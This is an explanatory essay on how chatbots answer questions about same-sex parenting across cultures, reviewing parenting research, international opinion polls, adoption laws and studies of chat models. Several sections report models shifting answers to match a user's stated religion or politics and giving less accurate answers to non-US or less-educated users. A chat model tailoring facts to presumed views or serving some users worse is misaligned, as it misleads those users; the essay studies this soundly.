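# How AI chatbots answer questions about same-sex parents across cultures, and whose norms they should follow

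## What does a question about same-sex parents ask, and how far do countries disagree?

People all over the world ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about family life, including whether two men should be able to adopt, whether divorce harms children, and whether homosexuality or abortion is wrong. Each chatbot runs on a chat model, which is a language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation. A chat model may answer the same question differently when the language changes, or when the user mentions a country or a religion. Some people regard this as ordinary tact, since a good human adviser also considers who is asking. Others think it is a mistake for a chatbot to tell a Swede one thing and a Nigerian another. Same-sex parents make a useful test case because public opinion and the law on them differ greatly between countries.

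The question "Are same-sex couples as good parents as other couples?" has three parts. The factual part is how children with two mothers or two fathers fare compared with other children. The legal part is who may adopt a child or register as its parent, and the moral part is what a family ought to be. An answer can take a stance on any of these. A stance here means a position on a contested question, whether stated outright or implied by emphasis.

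A model's answers about the law have to vary by country. Same-sex couples can adopt jointly in Spain but not in Poland, so telling couples in both countries the same thing would mislead one of them. Answers about research findings should not depend on the user's nationality. If a model tells Swedish users that the children do fine and Nigerian users that the children suffer, it is misreporting the research to at least one group.

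People disagree about whether the answer to the moral part should vary by culture at all. Normative cultural relativists hold that moral judgments should rest on the standards of the culture concerned and that differing cultural views deserve equal respect, which suggests that a model should adapt its answer to the culture. Someone who starts from a human rights standard, meaning a norm that protects every person whatever the local law or majority opinion, will want the same answer everywhere. A developer may instead prefer neutrality and have the model state the facts without taking a side on the moral question.

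People mix these parts together in conversation. But someone who believes that every child ought to have a mother and a father can accept every study of school results and still object, because the objection never depended on school results. Likewise, a supporter of equal treatment need not change their view if a study finds a modest average gap. Poverty predicts worse outcomes for children, yet hardly anyone concludes that poor couples should not be parents.

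### How children fare

Most reviewers of the research have concluded that children of same-sex couples do about as well as other children. The American Psychological Association supports adoption by same-sex couples and sees no evidence that their parenting causes harm. The American Medical Association supports letting one partner adopt the other's child, arguing that children without that legal tie can get worse health care. The American Sociological Association also reviewed the research and concluded that the differences that exist come largely from income and family stability, as quoted in The Journalist's Resource, a research guide for reporters.

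Individual studies of adoption have reached similar conclusions. A 2009 study of 1,384 adopted children found that behavioural problems did not depend on whether the parents were a same-sex or a different-sex couple. A 2010 study looked at young children who had lived since infancy in 56 lesbian and gay households. It found no significant link between the parents' sexual orientation and the children's adjustment.

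Dissenters fairly complain that many of the older studies used small, non-random samples. According to Unsafe Science's *New Vindication for the Regnerus Same-Sex Parenting Study*, one reviewer counted 47 studies from before 2010 and found that only four used a random sample and most had fewer than fifty children of gay parents. Small samples matter here because the studies report finding no difference between groups. With fifty children in each group, a standard test will reliably detect a gap only if it exceeds about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people spread around the average), so a smaller gap could be real and go unnoticed.

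Mark Regnerus, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin, tried to fix this with a large random sample. In 2011 a survey company asked about 15,000 American adults under 40 whether either of their parents had ever had a romantic relationship with someone of the same sex. The full survey went to 2,988 people, including all 236 who said yes. Regnerus compared those 236 with people whose biological parents were both alive and still married, across forty outcomes. In 2012 he reported that the 236 were more likely to be unemployed, to receive public assistance, to have drug problems and to have contemplated suicide. Even choosing the outcomes involved some moral judgment, since the forty included being in a homosexual relationship, which later analysts dropped because they considered it neither good nor bad.

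Critics objected to both groups in the comparison. The screening question included anyone whose mother or father had ever had a same-sex relationship, whether or not they had grown up with a same-sex couple. Simon Cheng and Brian Powell reanalysed the data in 2015 and judged about 44% of the 236 respondents misclassified or doubtful. Fifty-three had lived with their gay or lesbian parent for a year or less, including 24 who had never lived with that parent. One man with a gay father claimed to be seven feet eight inches tall, to weigh 88 pounds and to have married eight times. Powell said in Indiana University's *Negative findings for children of gay parents don't hold up to scrutiny* (2015) that the reanalysis led them to "seriously question the original conclusions".

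Michael Rosenfeld, another sociologist, objected to using lifelong intact marriages as the comparison, since children from most other kinds of family also look worse beside them. Rosenfeld compared people who had seen the same number of adults move in or out of the household while growing up. Regnerus replied that gay and lesbian parents have less stable relationships and that this instability is one way their children are harmed, so holding it constant hides part of the effect. Rosenfeld answered that much of the instability came from lesbian mothers losing custody of their children, which rarely happened to divorced straight mothers.

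In *Data Processing Multiverse Analysis of Regnerus and Critics*, Young and Cumberworth (2025) collected the choices that Regnerus and the critics had made (which cases to drop, whom to compare with whom, which background factors to hold constant), added some of their own, and ran every combination, about 2.65 million statistical models. They had expected the results to support the critics, but 76% of the models gave a negative and statistically significant result, and only 992 gave a positive one. The average gap was 0.48 of a standard deviation on an index of life outcomes, compared with 0.87 using Regnerus's own choices. Among the models that account for family instability, as Rosenfeld wanted, the average was 0.35.

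Defenders of the original study took this as vindication. Zeale's *Statistical analysis of now infamous gay parenting study confirms children fare better* quotes Paul Sullins, whose own 2015 study also reported worse outcomes, praising the Regnerus data as by far the largest representative set of its kind at the time. But Young and Cumberworth have serious doubts about the data that reanalysis cannot resolve. The screening question raised a heated political topic and probably attracted pranksters. Only 1.7% of the people screened said yes, so a few pranksters could distort the group badly. Nobody asked people from intact families whether relatives had moved in or out, which makes Rosenfeld's comparison less reliable too.

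The data still support a fairly narrow conclusion. Among Americans born roughly between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, people who reported that a parent had had a same-sex relationship were doing worse on average, though how much worse depends heavily on the comparison. Many of them had barely lived with that parent. The finding is only weak evidence about how a baby adopted by a same-sex couple today would fare.

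Government records are a better source because they cover whole populations and don't rely on volunteers. Young and Cumberworth cite a 2020 study of Dutch records in which Mazrekaj, De Witte and Cabus found that children of same-sex parents do better than average at school. *Parental Burnout and Its Antecedents among Same-Sex and Different-Sex Families* cites a population-level study by Kabatek and Perales (2021) with a similar result. These results are hard to reconcile with any large harm, but they do not prove better parenting, since couples who go to great lengths to have a child may differ from other parents in many ways. There is less evidence on behaviour. In *Behavioral Outcomes of Children with Same-Sex Parents in The Netherlands*, Mazrekaj, Fischer and Bos (2022) compared 62 children of same-sex parents with 72 others, drawn from a probability sample, and found no systematic differences,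 though a sample of that size would miss a small one.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). In their plan for a review, *Minority Stress and Positive Identity Aspects in Members of LGBTQ+ Parent Families*, Siegel, Legler and colleagues (2022) warned that their evidence would come mostly from Western countries with progressive laws. This is a limitation because children's surroundings may affect them. Siegel, Assenmacher and colleagues (2021), in *The Legal Vulnerability Model for Same-Sex Parent Families*, argue that a hostile legal climate probably interferes with parents' health and children's development. Within the United States, Lick and colleagues found better psychological outcomes for children of same-sex parents in areas with antidiscrimination laws.

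The facts may depend on where a family lives, but not on who is asking. A sound answer to the factual part of the question would therefore be the same in Stockholm and in Lagos: the children researchers have studied do about as well as other children, most of them live in rich Western countries, and families may face more strain where the law and their neighbours are hostile.

### What people in different countries think

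The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey, gives the widest view of public opinion. Respondents say whether they agree, disagree or neither agree nor disagree with the statement "Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples". Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexual couples are as good parents as* (2025) explains that the usual headline figure combines "agree" and "strongly agree". Equaldex's *Opinion on same-sex couples as parents*, a page in a collaborative database on LGBT law and opinion, lists the answers from 74 countries and territories between 2017 and 2020. On a simple average, 32.6% agreed and 42.8% disagreed, but few places were close to that average. About three quarters of people agreed in Sweden, compared with about one in thirty in Georgia.

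The polling company Ipsos asks a slightly different question, whether same-sex couples are "just as likely as other parents to successfully raise children". Equaldex's *Support for same-sex couples' parenting* gives the results for 2024, when Ipsos interviewed 18,515 people online in 26 countries. On average, 64% agreed and 27% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 81% in Sweden to 29% in Turkey. Ipsos (2025) repeated the question a year later, and the table shows the newer figures beside those from the WVS for some contrasting countries.

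| Country | WVS 2017–2020, agree | WVS 2017–2020, disagree | Ipsos 2025, agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 74.5% | 9.8% | 81% |
| Germany | 61.3% | 18.7% | 77% |
| Brazil | 51.8% | 28.5% | 61% |
| Japan | 43.8% | 10.0% | 46% |
| Hungary | 22.8% | 40.8% | 57% |
| Poland | 11.8% | 57.3% | 38% |
| China | 11.5% | 59.8% | not surveyed |
| Nigeria | 8.9% | 86.4% | not surveyed |
| Georgia | 3.4% | 82.3% | not surveyed |

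In Hungary, the two surveys put agreement 34 points apart, and a majority agrees in only one of them. Some of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion between the surveys, but some surely comes from the method. The WVS offers a middle answer, and 36% of Hungarians either chose it or gave no answer, while only 9% fall outside agreement and disagreement in the Ipsos figures. The Ipsos phrase "successfully raise children" calls for a prediction, whereas the WVS phrase "as good parents" also leaves room for the respondent's view of what a family should be, so a person might disagree with the WVS statement on either ground. This ambiguity affects the many researchers who use WVS items to score chat models, because they cannot tell from the item alone whether a model that departs from a country's answer has a fact wrong or reflects a different value.

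A chatbot could also misread low agreement as disapproval. In Japan, fewer than half of respondents agreed with the WVS statement, but only a tenth disagreed, and the rest took no side.

Opinion also changes over time, with average agreement across the 23 countries Ipsos surveyed in every round falling from 65% in 2021 to 61% in 2025. In a single year, agreement dropped from 58% to 46% in Japan and from 50% to 35% in Peru, both well beyond Ipsos's stated sampling error. Ipsos (2026), which asked about marriage but not parenting, found attitudes to LGBT rights broadly stable. On average, 53% supported letting same-sex couples marry, with 80% in favour in the Netherlands and 16% in Türkiye.

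These polls cover the poorer parts of the world badly. Ipsos cautions that its samples in Brazil, Thailand, Türkiye and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. In 2024, Pew Research Center interviewed 18,474 adults face to face in 15 middle-income countries and asked how they would feel if they had a child who came out as gay or lesbian. In Pew's *Many in middle-income countries are uncomfortable with hypothetically having a child who*, about nine in ten or more people in Ghana, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Turkey said they would be uncomfortable. Argentina was the only country where clearly more people said they would be comfortable (40%) than uncomfortable (32%). The question is only an indirect guide to views on same-sex parenting, because it is about gay children and, as Pew notes, a parent may feel uncomfortable out of fear for the child's safety.

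It is more useful for comparing groups within countries. In Mexico, 59% of people aged 50 or older said they would be uncomfortable, compared with 33% of those under 35. Mexicans with less schooling were 26 percentage points more likely to say so than those with more. In Turkey, the figure was 95% among people who call religion very important in their lives and 72% among the rest. In Bangladesh, Kenya and India, however, more educated people expressed more discomfort. Young women and young men also differ. Across the 26 countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey, 59% of women born since 1996 supported LGBT people being open about their sexuality or gender identity with everyone, compared with 38% of men the same age.

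A user's country is therefore weak evidence of their views. A chatbot that treated every Mexican user as uncomfortable would be wrong about two thirds of the young adults.

### Who may adopt

About 40 countries now let same-sex couples adopt a child jointly. ILGA World (2023), an international federation of LGBTI organisations, counted 33 UN member states in March 2023. Equaldex's *Same-sex adoption* later listed 38 countries, and the longest lists in 2026 reach 40. Estonia and Greece began allowing joint adoption in 2024 and Thailand in 2025. The total depends slightly on what is counted. Taiwan permits joint adoption but is not a UN member, and Italy appears on the longest lists because of a 2026 change that covers only the adoption of adults. Our World in Data's *Joint adoptions by same-sex partners* (2026) has a separate category for countries where the rules vary by region, as they do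 in Mexico.

Joint adoption is only one route to legal parenthood. The International Bar Association's *The international legal framework of adoption rights of the LGBTQI+ community* describes several arrangements that stop short of it for same-sex couples. Hong Kong and some Japanese prefectures allow only fostering or the adoption of a partner's child, and Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine allow a single person to adopt but not a same-sex couple. South Africa, where the Constitutional Court opened joint adoption to same-sex couples in 2002, is still an exception in Africa. Consensual same-sex acts remain a crime in 65 UN member states, according to ILGA World's *Pride Month* update of June 2026.

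Laws on same-sex parents are becoming more permissive in some countries and more restrictive in others. Ecuador has had same-sex marriage since 2019, but its constitution reserves joint adoption for different-sex couples, Scene Magazine reports. Gay people could still adopt individually until 14 August 2026, when a law took effect requiring single adopters to be heterosexual. The National Assembly passed it by 118 votes to none, with 25 abstentions, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch condemns Ecuador’s adoption law for discriminating against LGBT parents* (2026). The bill's stated purpose was to speed up adoptions and get children out of institutions sooner.

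Hungary closed the same route earlier and now plans to reopen it. Until late 2020, one partner in a same-sex couple could apply to adopt as a single person. Viktor Orbán's government then required all single applicants to seek approval from the family affairs minister, which amounted to a ban. The Straits Times' *Hungary PM Magyar says to scrap Orban-era restriction on gay adoption* (2026) reports that the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said on 12 September 2026 that the government would change the law. A chat model whose training text ends before that August would answer wrongly about Ecuador unless it looked up the current rules.

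Hungary also shows that "local norms" can mean either the law or majority opinion. In 2025, with the restriction in force, 57% of Hungarians told Ipsos that same-sex couples are as likely as others to raise children successfully. A model meant to follow Hungarian norms that year would have had to follow one or the other.

### How a chat model comes to give an answer

A chat model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer first trains it to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. At this stage, the model can continue an editorial in favour of gay adoption or a sermon against it, depending on how the text begins. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation. The developer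 gives it examples of good answers, has people or other models rate competing answers, and adjusts the numbers to make the better-rated kind more likely. Raters usually work from written guidelines, which can cover whether an answer to a moral question should give a verdict, lay out several views or decline.

After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use the chatbot, but the text it works from changes. That text includes instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, the conversation so far, and sometimes stored notes about the user. User context is the part that concerns the person, such as a country or a religion, whether the user mentioned it or the model inferred it. Researchers often go further with cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country would. Developers and governments can go further than that with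 localisation, which means adapting a model to a country's language, law or values, sometimes by training it again. A user who writes "I live in Lagos" before asking about adoption has only given context. They might want to know Nigerian law, they might want an answer that fits Nigerian opinion, or they might be making small talk.

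## Do chatbots answer differently when told a user's country or religion?

In early 2024, two widely used chatbots answered differently when told a user's country or religion. In *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*, published in Big Data & Society in December 2025, Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues entered remarks hostile to gay people into ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard, with and without a few words about the user's country or religion, and compared the replies. All the replies date from 3 February 2024. Google renamed Bard Gemini a few days later, and both companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the results describe only the older systems. The study is still useful because it appears to be the only published experiment that varies both country and religion and includes a statement about gay people adopting children.

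### The experiment

The team adapted eight statements from survey questions that measure homophobia. In five, the user says that being gay is not normal, is wrong, is immoral, is a sin or cannot be justified. In the other three, the user says that gay people should not have equal rights, should not marry or should not adopt children. Each statement had five versions, one with no context and four that opened with "I live in Russia", "I live in Saudi Arabia", "I am an Orthodox Christian" or "I am a Conservative Muslim". The team chose the two countries for their strict laws and conservative public opinion, and the two religious labels because earlier research links them to negative views of homosexuality.

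A chatbot can word its answer differently each time, so the team entered every version ten times on each system, always in a new chat. Eight statements in five versions, repeated ten times on two systems, gave 800 answers, all in English. For security reasons, the team connected through the United States even when the imaginary user lived in Russia or Saudi Arabia, so the test measured how the chatbots reacted to a sentence about the user's country, not to the user's location.

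In the prompts, the user states an opinion without asking a question. This is a harsher test than a parent's or student's question about whether children of same-sex couples do well, and the results may not carry over to a user with an open mind.

Three of the authors then read the answers and sorted passages into categories. Explicit support meant that the chatbot backed gay or LGBTQ+ people in its own voice, either in the first person or as a plain statement of fact, such as "Homosexuality is a natural variation of human sexuality". This included general warnings against harmful stereotypes. Implicit support meant a favourable view credited to someone else, such as a remark that the American Psychological Association wants parenting ability judged individually, regardless of sexual orientation. Other categories covered neutral remarks that opinions differ, calls to respect all opinions,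 hostile views credited to others, and open support for hostile views.

The study also looked for two kinds of argument. Text was coded as relativist if a single paragraph both attributed differences of opinion to culture or religion and urged respect for those differences. Text was coded as rights-based if it supported LGBTQ+ people by appealing to human rights, dignity or the harm that hostility does.

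All the percentages are shares of words, not of answers. If explicit support makes up 14% of ChatGPT's text, every answer might have contained one supportive sentence among six others, or a few answers might have been entirely supportive while the rest contained no explicit support.

### What changed with the user

The table gives the main results from Vicsek and colleagues. Each row covers 80 answers. The column of supportive words comes from multiplying the share of explicit support by the total number of words, and does not appear in the article.

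| Chatbot and user | Total words | Explicit support, share | Explicit support, words | Relativist, share | Rights-based, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no context | 13,699 | 14.2% | 1,944 | 13.5% | 4.0% |
| ChatGPT, Conservative Muslim | 13,265 | 7.5% | 1,000 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT, Orthodox Christian | 13,384 | 7.8% | 1,047 | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| ChatGPT, Saudi Arabia | 13,234 | 9.3% | 1,236 | 17.9% | 4.6% |
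| ChatGPT, Russia | 13,378 | 11.0% | 1,474 | 17.1% | 6.0% |
| Bard, no context | 10,626 | 53.7% | 5,705 | 0.6% | 19.9% |
| Bard, Conservative Muslim | 13,231 | 28.4% | 3,754 | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Bard, Orthodox Christian | 17,766 | 27.8% | 4,944 | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Bard, Saudi Arabia | 14,818 | 52.9% | 7,845 | 0.4% | 23.7% |
| Bard, Russia | 18,004 | 53.8% | 9,677 | 0.6% | 23.5% |

Even without context about the user, Bard and ChatGPT differed more from each other than either did from one user to the next. Bard devoted over half its words to explicit support for same-sex parents and often told users outright that it disagreed with them. ChatGPT devoted about a seventh of its words to explicit support and about as many to the importance of respecting diverse opinions.

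ChatGPT became less supportive in all four contexts, and the drop was larger for religion than for country. Support attributed to reputable bodies or to "many people" also fell, from 19.8% of the text to between 9.6% and 12.1%, while neutral remarks that opinions vary took up more of it. For the Conservative Muslim user, relativist passages grew to almost a quarter of the text. They shrank slightly for the Orthodox Christian user, perhaps because ChatGPT tended to point out disagreement within Christianity rather than between cultures.

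Bard's answers changed with the user's religion but hardly at all with their country. Its share of explicit support was the same for a user in Russia as for a user who gave no background, but fell by roughly half when the user gave either religion. Rights-based argument rose a little for the two countries and fell from a fifth of the text to about a twentieth for the two religions. The paper suggests that people usually discuss religion in terms of values, whereas a country has laws that anyone can judge against human rights standards.

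Whether Bard counts as relativist depends on how relativism is defined. Bard almost never urged respect for differing cultural views, but it gave religious users less supportive answers, which the paper calls a relativist logic. A developer who searched Bard's answers for relativist phrases would have missed this difference.

ChatGPT's wording may also be less relativist than it looks. In an informal test using statements in favour of LGBTQ+ rights, ChatGPT again replied that it is important to respect diverse opinions. A stock phrase used whatever the user believes sounds more like an attempt at neutrality than relativism. The near doubling for the Muslim user is better evidence of adaptation, because a stock phrase alone would not explain it.

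### Shares and words

Whether Bard expressed more support to the user in Russia depends on whether support is measured as a share of words or a number of words. With no context, Bard wrote 10,626 words, of which 53.69%, or about 5,705, were explicit support. For the user in Russia, it wrote 18,004 words, of which 53.75%, or about 9,677, were explicit support. The share barely changed, but the number of supportive words rose by 70%, from about 71 to about 121 per answer across 80 answers.

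The reverse happened with the Orthodox Christian user. The share of explicit support in Bard's answers fell by nearly half, but the answers were so much longer that the number of supportive words fell by only 13%, compared with 34% for the Conservative Muslim user. ChatGPT's answers hardly changed in length, so its support for the Muslim user dropped by about half, whether measured by share or by number of words.

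The share of supportive text is a better guide to emphasis, since a user who reads two paragraphs of sympathetic explanation before one paragraph of disagreement will probably take away a softer message. The word count is a better guide to whether the user saw the argument at all. By word count, Bard gave the Orthodox Christian nearly as much supportive text as the user with no context, but far less than the users in Russia and Saudi Arabia. It also surrounded that text with other material.

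Much of that other material was neutral. In the Muslim version, 42.5% of Bard's text fell into a residual category that the researchers considered irrelevant to support. Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, an earlier version of the article, that this category included background information, remarks that the user's beliefs explained the user's opinion, and, from Bard, advice to approach faith as an individual. But hostile views attributed to others took up 9.4% of Bard's answers to the Orthodox Christian, or about 1,670 words, compared with about 25 words when the user gave no context. In one such passage, Bard listed reasons why some Orthodox Christians oppose equal rights for gay people, including fear for the traditional family.

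Whether that counts as giving way to the user is debatable. A Christian who wants to understand the church's position could fairly expect a chatbot to describe it, and describing a view is different from endorsing it. But this user hadn't asked the chatbot to describe anything, and had just said that gay people should not have equal rights.

ChatGPT's warnings also changed. A separate notice that the content might violate OpenAI's policy appeared above every answer to a user without context. It took up 14.9% of the words, or about 26 words per answer. If its length never varied, the shares for the other users imply that it appeared above nearly all the answers in the two country versions, around 54 of the 80 for the Conservative Muslim and only about 34 of the 80 for the Orthodox Christian. The same hostile remark therefore seems to have triggered a warning less often when it included a religious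 label. Because the notice may come from a separate filter rather than the chat model, the main result is worth checking without it. With those words excluded from the totals, explicit support still falls by about half, from 16.7% of ChatGPT's text for the user without context to 8.4% for the Muslim user.

### Less support, but little open hostility

Vicsek and colleagues found very little text that openly endorsed hostile views. The highest share in any version was 1.6% of the words, from Bard when the user gave no context. ChatGPT reached 1.1% for the Conservative Muslim user, about 140 words across 80 answers. Even these passages were mild. The chatbots said, for example, that it is fine for users to have their own perspective, and Bard often went on to disagree in the same sentence.

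Neither chatbot told a Muslim or a Russian that gay people deserve fewer rights. ChatGPT in particular moved from weak support towards saying that people's views differ. Anyone who wants chatbots to apply human rights standards everywhere, as the authors do, will see this as a retreat, while a reader who prefers neutrality may think the Muslim user got the better answer and will object mainly that other users didn't get the same one.

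Part of the change could be appropriate on almost any view. Whether being gay "is a sin" is partly a question about religious doctrine, so a sensible reply depends on the religion. A chatbot has much less reason to adapt its reply to the adoption statement, because the findings on children raised by same-sex couples do not depend on the user's religion. The published tables pool all eight statements, so they do not show whether support fell equally for these two statements, or fell steeply for the one on sin and not at all for the one on adoption.

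The adoption result is therefore unknown. The experiment produced 100 answers to the adoption statement, ten for each combination of chatbot and user. A separate count would have to start from the dataset deposited in the online repository figshare, and ten answers per combination would support only rough conclusions. The text of the two versions offers a few hints. In answers about adoption, some passages stressed the child's well-being without connecting it to gay parents, and the paper puts these in its residual category. A reader might well take such a remark as doubt about gay parents, or as a polite way of changing the subject.

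All four contexts suggest a conservative setting, and the study did not include a user in Sweden or a member of a church that marries same-sex couples. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether ChatGPT adapted to conservative values or just cut supportive text because it had another topic to cover. Bard's results count against the second explanation, at least for Bard, because naming a country lengthened its answers without lowering the share of support. The Muslim user is also labeled "Conservative" while the Christian user is not, so any difference between the answers they received may reflect that adjective rather than the religion.

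The smaller differences may also be noise. The article includes no significance tests and no figure for how often the coders agreed, and it covers only eight statements, each repeated ten times. A drop from 14.2% to 11.0%, as for ChatGPT and the user in Russia, could easily come from chance or from borderline coding decisions. Chance is unlikely to explain the halving that occurred for both religious labels on both systems. One table also lists Bard's residual share without context as 18.2%, while another lists it as 16.2%. The higher figure is an error, since only the lower one makes the column add up to 100%, but it doesn't affect the results above.

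### Do real users reveal this much?

Vicsek and colleagues acknowledge that few people tell a chatbot they are a Conservative Muslim before giving their opinion of gay people. But they argue that a chatbot can pick up the same information from a user's profile, the wording of a prompt or stored conversations.

Stored memory makes it more plausible than it was in 2024 that a chatbot will have details about a user's background when it answers, although religion is a partial exception. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy bars ChatGPT from saving sensitive facts such as a user's race, religion or health unless the user explicitly asks. A chatbot can still save opinions associated with a religion. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up new ChatGPT accounts and tried to get the chatbot to remember views on abortion, guns,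 vaccination and diversity programmes. Repeating the bare statements ten times had no effect. When the researchers instead discussed abortion with ChatGPT, giving reasons and answering its questions, after eight messages it saved a note that the user "strongly supports abortion rights". A user who talks at length about a family decision might prompt a similar note without meaning to.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, eight questions on other subjects in new chats. They compared a user with typical Republican views, one with typical Democratic views and one with no stated views. ChatGPT's reasoning and vocabulary matched the politics it had inferred. The user with Republican views got more mentions of "economy" and "local", and the user with Democratic views got more of "democracy" and "global". The results differed little between views in stored memory and views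 in custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves. The study is small and relies mostly on close reading. It also used abortion only as a clue to the user's politics, so it does not show whether ChatGPT would have answered a question about abortion differently.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, or to have tested whether a user's country, religion or stored memory changes how such models answer questions about LGBTQ+ or family topics. In tests by several teams on other subjects, newer models usually did adapt to the user.

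The largest of these tests is about politics in Brazil. Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, gave 21 models 56 pairs of opposing statements, one from the left and one from the right, and asked how strongly they agreed with each. The researchers either told the models nothing about the user or told them that the user was on the left or on the right. They used the 47,376 ratings to place each model on a scale from −4 (fully left) to +4 (fully right). Without information about the user, 20 of the 21 models were left of the midpoint. When told the user was on the right, every model moved to the right, and most crossed the midpoint.

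GPT-5 nano and Google's Gemma 3 27B were among the models that shifted most, while Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed fairly close to their starting positions. Larger models were no steadier than smaller ones. Shifts were big on the economy and security and small on corruption and democratic institutions. Family life was not among the seven subjects, and it is hard to guess which group it would resemble. A rating scale also forces a model to choose a number, whereas in a conversation it could explain both sides. Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, recommends that users ask for a neutral analysis with arguments for and against, as La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*. The experiment did not test whether such a request works.

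A model may respond to the opinions users state or to the views associated with their group. Every hostile statement in the 2024 experiment included an opinion, so that experiment could not measure the effect of an identity label alone. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events about American policy, and gave them a description of the user's political group, the user's opinion, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

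Some models responded more to the user's opinion and others more to the user's group, and a model's response to one did not reliably predict its response to the other. When a user gave both, the answer generally shifted less than the sum of the two separate shifts. If family questions work the same way, the ChatGPT and Bard figures may understate the effect of a religious label, because those users had already declared a hostile opinion. Identifying as Muslim might change the answer more for a user who simply asks whether same-sex couples make good parents than for one who first condemns them. This is a guess, because Fu and colleagues asked about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Their closest match to a religious user was a group called "Faith and Flag Conservatives", whose description also covered its members' politics, age and race.

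The researchers gave five of the models an ideological character of their own. This changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far the user could then shift their answers.

The best recent evidence on country concerns manners. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) asked models to choose between a person's preference and a local custom in situations where the two conflict, such as when a visitor in Afghanistan would rather not cover her hair. Across six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, the country shifted the choice by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models were more likely to favor the preference in Western and Latin American settings, and the custom in much of Asia and the Middle East. People in five countries who were given such situations agreed with one another least when judging their own culture. The models often matched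 the majority's choice but poorly reproduced how divided people were. A chatbot that handled same-sex parenting this way would treat a society's norm as more settled than the society's members do.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on standard questions about emotions after placing a user profile in their memory. The models interpreted identical scenarios differently depending on the user's religion, gender and age. This suggests that a religious label can influence answers even where religion has no obvious bearing, although judging what someone feels is very different from judging whether they should be allowed to adopt.

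A user's background can also affect factual accuracy, and respect for cultural differences does not justify less accurate answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 sometimes gave less accurate answers to users from outside the United States and to those with weaker English or less education, and refused to answer them more often, according to MIT's *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*. Those models are old too, and the finding does not concern research on families. But if a newer model still did this, a Nigerian asking how children of same-sex parents fare could get a worse summary of the evidence than an American, even if no assumptions about Nigerian values affected the answer.

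Anyone who repeats the 2024 experiment will have to decide how to reveal the user's background. Researchers have had the user state it, put it in a profile or added it as a line of stored memory, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues can lead to different conclusions about the same models. A new test would therefore need several kinds of cue and, ideally, a Swedish user as well as the Saudi one.

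A study of this question could also build on how newer chatbots answer when they know nothing about the user. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), experts rated eight free chatbots in 2025 on subjects including LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt. Several of the chatbots described police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations in detail, and answers about Egypt tied with those about Brazil for the highest factual score among the 15 countries. The evaluators asked their questions in Arabic as well as English, but never told the chatbots that the user lived in Cairo.

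## Does the language of the question change the answer?

Many people never tell a chatbot where they live, but the language they write in can suggest it. A question in Polish probably comes from Poland and one in Swedish from Sweden, so a chat model could fit its answer to the language alone. It might do so without anyone intending it, if it learned different things from Polish and Swedish texts about homosexuality. Several teams have therefore asked the same models the same questions in different languages. The answers often differ, but it is much less clear whether those differences match the differences in opinion between speakers of those languages.

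### Homosexuality, abortion and divorce in dozens of languages

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) reports the most direct test on family questions. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 13 items that appear in both the WVS and the similar European Values Study. Each item names an action, such as homosexuality, abortion, divorce, casual sex or cheating on taxes, which the respondent rates from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers copied the items from the questionnaires used in each country, put each one to the model ten times per language and averaged the answers. The 13 items did not include the WVS statement about same-sex couples as parents, so the item on homosexuality comes closest.

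When interviewers had used several languages, the team weighted each language by its share of the interviews. In Nigeria's score, for example, English counts for about 55%, Hausa for 28%, Yoruba for 14% and Igbo for 3%.

The model's answers varied with the language, but not in a way that reproduced the differences in opinion between countries. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's average answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, whatever the language.

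To measure this flattening, the researchers compared the distance between two countries in the surveys with the distance between them in the model's answers. They squared the gap between the two countries' averages on each item, averaged those squares and took the square root. If, on a single item, people average 8 in one country and 2 in another, while the model averages 7 and 6 in the two languages, the distance shrinks from 6 points to 1. Over all the items, distances shrank mainly between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world, and tended to grow slightly within each group. The researchers trace most of the shrinkage to the five items on sex, family and euthanasia.

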